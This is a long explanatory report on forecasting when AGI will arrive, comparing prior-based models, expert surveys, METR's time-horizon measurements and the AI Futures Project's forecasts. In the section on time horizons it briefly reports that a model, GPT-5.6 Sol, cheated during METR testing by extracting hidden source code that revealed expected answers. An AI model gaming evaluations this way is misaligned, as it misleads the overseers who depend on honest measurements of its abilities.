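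He then combined the three measures, giving each an initial weight of 30% and keeping 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other inputs he found plausible, the 2036 figure ranged from 1% to 18%.

Computation has grown much faster than in Davidson's lower projection, which has the largest training run of 2036 costing $100 million on hardware 100 times cheaper per operation than in 2020. That run would use roughly 2,200 times the 3×10^23 FLOP he gave for GPT-3. Grok 4 reached about 1,700 times GPT-3's total in 2025. On this measure, developers ran most of the trials expected over 16 years in only five. If none of them produced AGI, each failure lowers the estimated chance of success per trial, but continued growth at this pace would also bring many more trials before 2036.

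A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 guide to Davidson's method, objected that the idea of a clear-cut "first trial" makes no sense, and called the approach useless. Davidson did not think that research literally consists of separate attempts with the same chance of success. A forecaster can start with a judgement such as "a 10% chance within 20 years" and calculate the first-trial probability from that, so the length of a trial hardly affects the answer. The original judgement is largely a guess, which is a more serious problem.

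### What the two methods assume about progress

Multiplying the probabilities of the ten steps assumes that all ten are still ahead and that every one must succeed by the deadline. Davidson did not assume this. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these gave yearly chances of success within a factor of two of his simpler model's. These models leave open how many steps remain, so there might be only one left.

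Davidson's framework takes account of research effort but not partial success. He acknowledged that it leaves out how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it, which many people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best AI systems were then so far from AGI. Given the results of 2025 and 2026, the omission probably now makes them too low.

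If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, for example, his calendar-year calculation lowers the chance for the following year from 1 in 369 to 1 in 370. The adjustment would be the same whether AI systems had proved theorems that year or had not improved at all. The calculation then gives about a 4% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2043, which is about ten times Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure, though for a less demanding kind of AGI. Prediction markets, whose traders can take recent results into account, had central estimates in the 2030s by early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues.

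## What expert surveys count as feasible

Davidson's framework leaves out how close researchers have come to AGI. Surveys include that judgement by collecting probabilities from people who build AI systems or follow the field closely. The answers depend heavily on the wording. A well-informed person might give different dates for when AGI will exist, when some laboratory could build it, and when customers will be able to buy it at a certain price.

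### A machine for most professions

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). They used a new term because familiar ones such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" were associated with particular camps. They defined an HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they put the probability of such a machine existing at 10%, 50% and 90%. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

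| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
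| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

This milestone requires only that a capable machine exist, whatever it costs to run. A machine that did a typist's job for a million dollars a day would count as able to do it. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have defined "most". If it means more than half of all professions, a machine could qualify without being able to drive a lorry or serve in a shop. It probably could not if "most" means the professions that most working people do.

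Respondents' use of the "never" box shows that most were much less sure about when HLMI would exist than about whether it ever would. Of the 170 respondents, 28 (16.5%) ticked the box for 90%, meaning that they put the chance of HLMI ever existing below 90%, though they may still have expected it soon. Only seven (4.1%) ticked it for 50%, meaning that they thought HLMI would probably never exist, and only two (1.2%) put the chance of its ever existing below 10%.

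Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their medians. This hardly affects the median for the 50% question, which had only seven such answers, but it matters more for the 90% question. If all 170 people answered that question, 28 said "never" and 142 gave a year, with a median of 2075. Counting "never" as later than any date moves the median up 14 places in the list, to a year after 2075.

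Some respondents may not have thought the matter through. When asked earlier which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, that means nobody will ever build an HLMI, yet hardly anyone went on to give it a chance below 10%. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough.

Respondents were far more pessimistic about a more demanding milestone. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College to mark 50 years of AI research, the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 (41%) chose "never". Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results, also report that only 14% chose "never" when asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.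 The word "every" probably explains much of the difference, because it can lead people to think of consciousness, emotion or whatever else they believe a machine cannot have, whereas a machine that can do most professions would need these only if the work required them.

### Every task or every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey that asks directly about feasibility. In October 2023 they collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They kept the name HLMI but set a higher standard, requiring that machines without human help "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told participants to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

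That instruction excludes people's decision not to adopt a technology, which is the last obstacle between its being possible and its being used. The cost condition still applies, so "feasible" here means roughly what "feasible in practice" means. For 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to.

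A random subset of the participants answered a question about occupations instead of tasks. "Full automation of labour" happens when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This question came with the same instruction about feasibility and adoption. The results were very different:

| Milestone | Answers | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
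| HLMI (every task) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The gap of 69 years is surprising, and its direction is stranger than its size. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, and for any year *t*

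**P(full automation by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)**

Survey respondents expect full automation to come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If anything, it should come earlier, because HLMI also covers tasks that are nobody's job. HLMI also requires that machines "can accomplish" the tasks, while full automation requires only that such machines "could be built".

The gap also appeared in earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. Differences between the researchers who answered each question cannot explain it, because the questions were assigned at random.

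Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but mention two differences between the questionnaires. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". And before the question about full automation, participants estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it.

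The missing assumption about disruption could explain some of the delay, but hardly 69 years of it unless researchers thought a catastrophe was almost inevitable. The questions leading up to the one about full automation seem more important. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. Without that preparation, people asked about "every task" may think of the tests on which AI systems have been improving rather than nursing or plumbing.

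Some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction. Even Sarma and colleagues, who review the survey, describe full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question explicitly excludes deployment. Others may think that an occupation is more than its tasks. A head teacher, for example, has to decide which of a hundred things to do first and live with the results for years, and a machine that could do each thing separately might still do the job badly. This view is reasonable and fits current systems' trouble with long projects. But a head teacher's decisions are tasks too, so the objection works only if "every task" is read as "every short task".

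Grace and colleagues also estimated the date without using either definition. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This suggests that the HLMI answers better reflect what researchers think about technical progress. But the projection assumes a constant rate and covers each area separately, so it does not show that those answers are right.

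### Two ways to ask for a date

Grace and colleagues found another large effect by changing only the form of the answer, although a person with a settled opinion would give matching answers in both forms. Half the participants received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half received years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. Participants who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

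The published date of 2047 combines the two halves. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, giving the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. They then averaged all the curves. The average crosses 50% in 2047, so the date is not a median forecast in the ordinary sense.

Suppose three researchers reach a 50% chance after 10, 20 and 200 years, and each thinks the chance of success is the same every year. The median answer is 20 years, but the average of their probability curves reaches 50% after just over 25. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the analyst has to make judgements both when fitting the curves and when averaging them. Every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, so the method treats a researcher who thinks HLMI may never be feasible as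 one who thinks it is a long way off. Müller and Bostrom's survey had a "never" box, which allowed those two opinions to be recorded separately.

The form of an answer can matter even more when probabilities are small. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. A group asked for odds of "1 in X", with examples such as death by lightning, gave 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. In its *FAQ* on the survey by Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts doubts that this result is typical, since nobody seems to have repeated it. Forecasts of AGI dates are less vulnerable to this effect, because most respondents do not think the probability of AGI is tiny.

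Under any of these wordings, the researchers thought machines able to outperform people at everything were a realistic prospect. But a single date such as 2047 is more precise than their answers justify. Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in the FAQ that individual predictions vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, though the group's combined judgement could still be good.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon". The latest published answers were therefore still those from 2023, which predate all the AI results of 2025 and 2026. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a first-hand account by an academic AI researcher, reports that opinion has since changed so much that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do any time soon.

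### AGI that people can buy

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to question the same people every month. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, little earlier work had documented the full range of expert and public opinion.

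The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a question about AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
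- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This target is easier than the HLMI of Grace and colleagues in some ways and harder in others. It excludes physical work, so an AGI need not be able to install a kitchen. It also allows a system to cost more than a person. If an hour of a lawyer's work costs $100, an AGI could use up to $500 of computation to do the same work. Few firms would pay that for routine work, so AGI in this sense could exist for some time without replacing many lawyers. The target is harder in that the system must be on sale. A system that a laboratory kept for its own research would not count, however capable it was.

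The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median arrival year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median arrival year, on the same assumption, was 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that there will be no AGI this century. To include it, multiply the two probabilities:

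**0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4**

So the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. They also imply about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

These figures are approximate because the median of a set of products is not usually the product of the medians. For example, one expert might give a 100% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. A second might give 80% and 20%, and a third 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 50%, 16% and 27%, with a median of 27%. Other combinations can give a median above 40%. An exact answer requires each expert's pair of numbers.

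The 80% also covers only the period up to 2100, so it is not the chance that AGI can ever be built. It depends, too, on how the Institute will settle the question, because the panel forecast whether more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. This gives the organisers a definite outcome to score when no laboratory test covers every non-physical occupation, but it makes the forecast depend on people's willingness to agree. A system might meet both conditions in 2045 but take several years to convince a majority, because falling short in a single occupation would disqualify it. The argument over whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI shows how long such disputes could last. A majority could also wrongly accept a system that had not been tested in most occupations.

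The Institute's post gives two definitions of AGI. The main text uses the two conditions above, while a footnote dates AGI to the first year in which a commercial system does better than the best human at "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The footnote is stricter in one way, because beating the best person is much harder than beating nine professionals in ten. It is looser in other ways, because "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations and there is no cost limit. The panel was probably using the main text's definition, since the post gives it alongside the results, but a reader who saw only the footnote would think the 2050 date referred to a different event.

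Experts in the same wave answered a question about which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The Institute's post mentions the question but doesn't report the answers, so readers can't tell from it whether the experts who expect a long wait are thinking of electricity, regulation or missing ideas.

### A vote share reported as a probability

An earlier question, from LEAP's first wave in 2025, led to a public correction. The Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. The scenarios described what AI would be able to do, not how widely people would use it.

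A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that the survey offered no option for little or no progress. Its author thought that the slow scenario already described something close to AGI, and that presenting it as the lowest option could raise everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the closest scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

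That reply addresses the missing option but not how the scenarios might influence people's expectations. To measure that effect, the Institute would have to give another group a version whose slowest scenario has less progress and compare the answers. In hindsight, the slow scenario doesn't look far-fetched, at least for intellectual work. In that scenario, AI rarely produces novel solutions to difficult problems, and GPT-6.2 Astra's ideas for the spanning-tree method went beyond that four years before the scenario's date.

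The more serious mistake was in the reporting. *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the project, originally said that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030. The Institute had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability she gives to "rapid" being the panel's verdict. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and nearly everyone else "moderate". She answers 23%, though she sees no chance that "rapid" will be the verdict. Another thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will advance so fast that 92% of the panel chooses "rapid", and a 75% chance that nobody does. His expected share is 0.25 × 92%, which is also 23%. The survey can't distinguish between these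 experts, though only the second takes rapid progress seriously.

The blogger titotal helped persuade the Institute to change the report in December 2025. It now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, not the size of the majority.

### Judgements about a route

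A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in 2025, seems more pessimistic than the others. Of 475 respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The figure applies only to scaling current approaches, though sceptics often quote it as if most researchers thought AGI infeasible.

The question was about one route to AGI, and people who reject that route may expect another to succeed. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 15% chance of producing AGI by 2050. If scaling fails, she thinks there is a 45% chance that new methods will succeed by then. Her overall forecast is

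**0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 ≈ 53%**

A researcher could be among the 76% of AAAI respondents who doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI and still think AGI by 2050 more likely than not. The AAAI result is therefore compatible with the 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 that Grace and colleagues found. It mainly counts against forecasts such as Cotra's, which assume that more computation and steady improvements in method will be enough.

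The 76%'s view is also hard to test because "current approaches" is ambiguous. It could mean training ever larger networks on more text, or everything that laboratories were doing in 2025, such as training models to reason by rewarding correct answers. If AGI comes from large neural networks after a dozen further improvements in training, some of those researchers will say that scaling produced it, and others will credit a new approach.

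Experts have not been especially good at predicting which approaches would matter. When Müller and Bostrom asked which might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 47.9% of respondents chose cognitive science, 39.6% artificial neural networks, 37.3% faster hardware and 35.5% large datasets. Today's leading models depend on the last three, yet fewer than half of respondents selected each one, although they could choose as many approaches as they liked. Almost a third (32.5%) selected methods that were "currently completely unknown", and they may still turn out to be right.

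Opinions about routes also varied much more between groups than opinions about dates. In the AGI conference group, 46% thought that copying a brain in software might contribute, compared with none of the most-cited authors. The two groups' median years for a 50% chance were only ten years apart.

### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom knew that their sample was not neutral. They had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied two of their four groups, and people who attend a conference on AGI tend to believe in it. The AGI group provided 72 of the 170 answers, which helps to explain why the overall median was 2040 when the other three groups gave 2048 to 2050. The philosophers' conference was more sceptical, with Dreyfus among its main speakers. Even this group expected HLMI by 2048, which suggests that enthusiasm for AGI moved the date by only about a decade.

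Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the six venues, around 20,000 people, rather than choosing experts by reputation. They described the survey's subject only as the future of AI progress. They offered payment and sent several reminders, and about 15% replied.

A low response rate can bias a survey, however large the sample, if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. If 15% of the people invited reply, and 50% of them expect HLMI by a certain year compared with 40% of those who don't reply, the true share is 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40%, or 41.5%. The survey result would be 8.5 percentage points too high, and collecting 2,778 answers instead of 278 at the same response rate would not reduce that error.

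AI Impacts compared participation rates where it could. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person invited, but since they made up only a tenth of the field, this lowered their share of the sample by just three or four percentage points. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and they expected HLMI sooner than others did, so a representative sample would probably have given an earlier date. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part. None of these comparisons can show whether people stayed away because of their opinions.

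At least one prominent researcher, former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected to the questions on extinction, not those about dates, but views on the two may be related. AI Impacts replies that few people can have left for this reason, since 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. That figure leaves out people who never answered a question, though only about 15% of those who looked at the opening questions left without answering.

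Professional habits may matter as much as who replies. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* says that academic researchers became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", periods when the field had lost its reputation by promising too much. That caution might lead them to give late dates. People who enjoy forecasting AI may err toward early ones. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its previous forecasting survey, which was open to volunteers, produced a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task.

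| Who answered | What machines must do | Cost limit | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | None | 2040 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better than human workers | Cheaper than people | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than people | 2116 |
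| LEAP experts, 2026 | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Five times human labour | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project volunteers | Every cognitive task, better than people | None stated | 2030 |

Reading these dates as a trend, or averaging them, would be a mistake. The volunteers' date is 17 years before the published researchers' date for HLMI, but the volunteers' question left out physical work, they chose to take part, and they answered later, after more progress in AI. To separate these influences, a survey would have to ask both groups the same question at the same time. LEAP comes closest, and its experts and superforecasters differed by only three years.

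Most of these surveys also leave open what happens if people decide to stop developing AGI. Müller and Bostrom, like Grace and colleagues in their HLMI question, told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. A ban on training larger models might count as such a disruption, in which case the forecasts of 2040 and 2047 do not apply to a world with a ban. Researchers are now less sure that work should continue at its present pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is an opinion about what people should build, and someone can hold it because they think AGI is feasible soon.

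## How forecasts have moved and how accurate they were

People have predicted human-level AI since the first computers, and most of the dates they gave have passed. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would be able to imitate a person in typed conversation. He expected an average questioner to have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the computer after five minutes. No program came close in 2000. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which questioners judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Turing's forecast, which covered only conversation, was about 25 years too early.

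In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do" within twenty years. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists several similar misses. The mathematician I. J. Good thought an "ultraintelligent machine" more likely than not by 2000, and Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The archive leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't show how often such predictions are right.

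In "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They found little difference between experts' dates and non-experts', or between then-current predictions and those that had already failed.

If experts had known something useful about the date, their answers should have differed from everyone else's. Someone who predicts every year that AGI is twenty years away will be right only once, by accident. The study is a good reason to distrust a bare date from an expert, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far away, because an uninformed forecast can be too late as easily as too early. Armstrong and Sotala also noted that experts judge best when they learn of their mistakes quickly. Someone who predicts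 AGI in twenty years gets no such feedback for two decades.

### METR's time horizon

Newer forecasts start from quantities that researchers can measure every few months. The most influential is the time horizon, which researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

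METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times that successful people took. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

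**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)**

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on to a forum. Those two numbers make *k* about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 about a two-thirds chance on a one-hour task and about a one-quarter chance on an eight-hour task.

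A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Many people misread it as how long a system can work alone, but AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR also compares AI with people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

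Forecasters care most about the trend. Wijk and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but since 2024 it has doubled around every four months. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which is more than four years at the older rate and about two and a half at the newer one.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift a forecast by 1.2 doublings, which is only about five months at the recent rate.

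Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the early part of the trend may expect too much. Cheating also makes time horizons harder to estimate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

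By May 2026 the best models were also exceeding the range of the tests, which cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated results, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

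AI models did much worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work rarely has the checkable answers that training relies on.

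### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The project's forecasting model uses measurements such as the time horizon to estimate when AI will reach certain milestones. The first is an "Automated Coder", AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is an easier target than AGI because an Automated Coder need not be any good at law or even at choosing research projects.

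The original version of the model relied on time horizons. Each forecaster chose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculated how much effective computation developers would need to reach it and when they would do so. The choice of horizon was largely guesswork. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, cut his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). This change removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the rate he assumed.

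Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted in August that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the date, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They prefer uplift, and offer a simple version of the calculation:

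**months until Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]**

Here *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and *D* is the number of months in which *u* − 1 doubles. The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and so a forecast of May 2028.

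The estimate of present uplift is the weak point. An earlier METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, but they may overrate their own company's tools. With the other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Much of the disagreement about the date therefore comes from different estimates of uplift, which a good experiment could measure.

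METR has started to run such experiments. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The pilot used only one task and compared a newer model with an older one rather than with no AI, so the 1.8 can't go directly into the formula.

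The three methods gave similar dates in August, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be. The table shows how the forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder have moved.

| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
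|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August medians are based on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the uncertainty around them is wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

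In January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034, but by October he and his colleagues had moved their dates earlier twice. That month, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported the January revision, which could easily have led readers to believe that these forecasters were becoming more cautious.

The forecasts moved again in November, after METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, presumably because 2^0.8 is about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the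 model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

The model simulates many futures with different inputs, and part of their response to the surprise was to keep only those in which AI was already speeding up progress by the amount METR had estimated. In these futures, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that this milestone would probably come in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

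Much depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If the true figure were 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it in the same sense, AI would have multiplied the pace by only 1.3. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning behind the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Filtering also makes the model fit a result to which it gave a very low probability, without showing whether the rest of the model is right.

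### How recent forecasts scored

Several forecasts from 2025 and 2026 have already come due, or events have overtaken them.

| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench score (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
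| OSWorld score (computer use), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Benjamin Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

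Epoch AI reviewed the AI Digest survey, in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Most were early in their careers, so the group was not typical. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close, and apart from Cybench the largest error was about 13 percentage points. But they expected barely half the revenue that AI companies achieved. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion. Many also assumed that revenue would grow at most threefold, which would have produced only $19 billion even from the correct figure, while actual revenue grew almost fivefold. They also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

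In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, drew a stronger conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He compared 18 months of events with his own published forecasts and with those of superforecasters, AI experts, the public and company leaders. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that when a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18.

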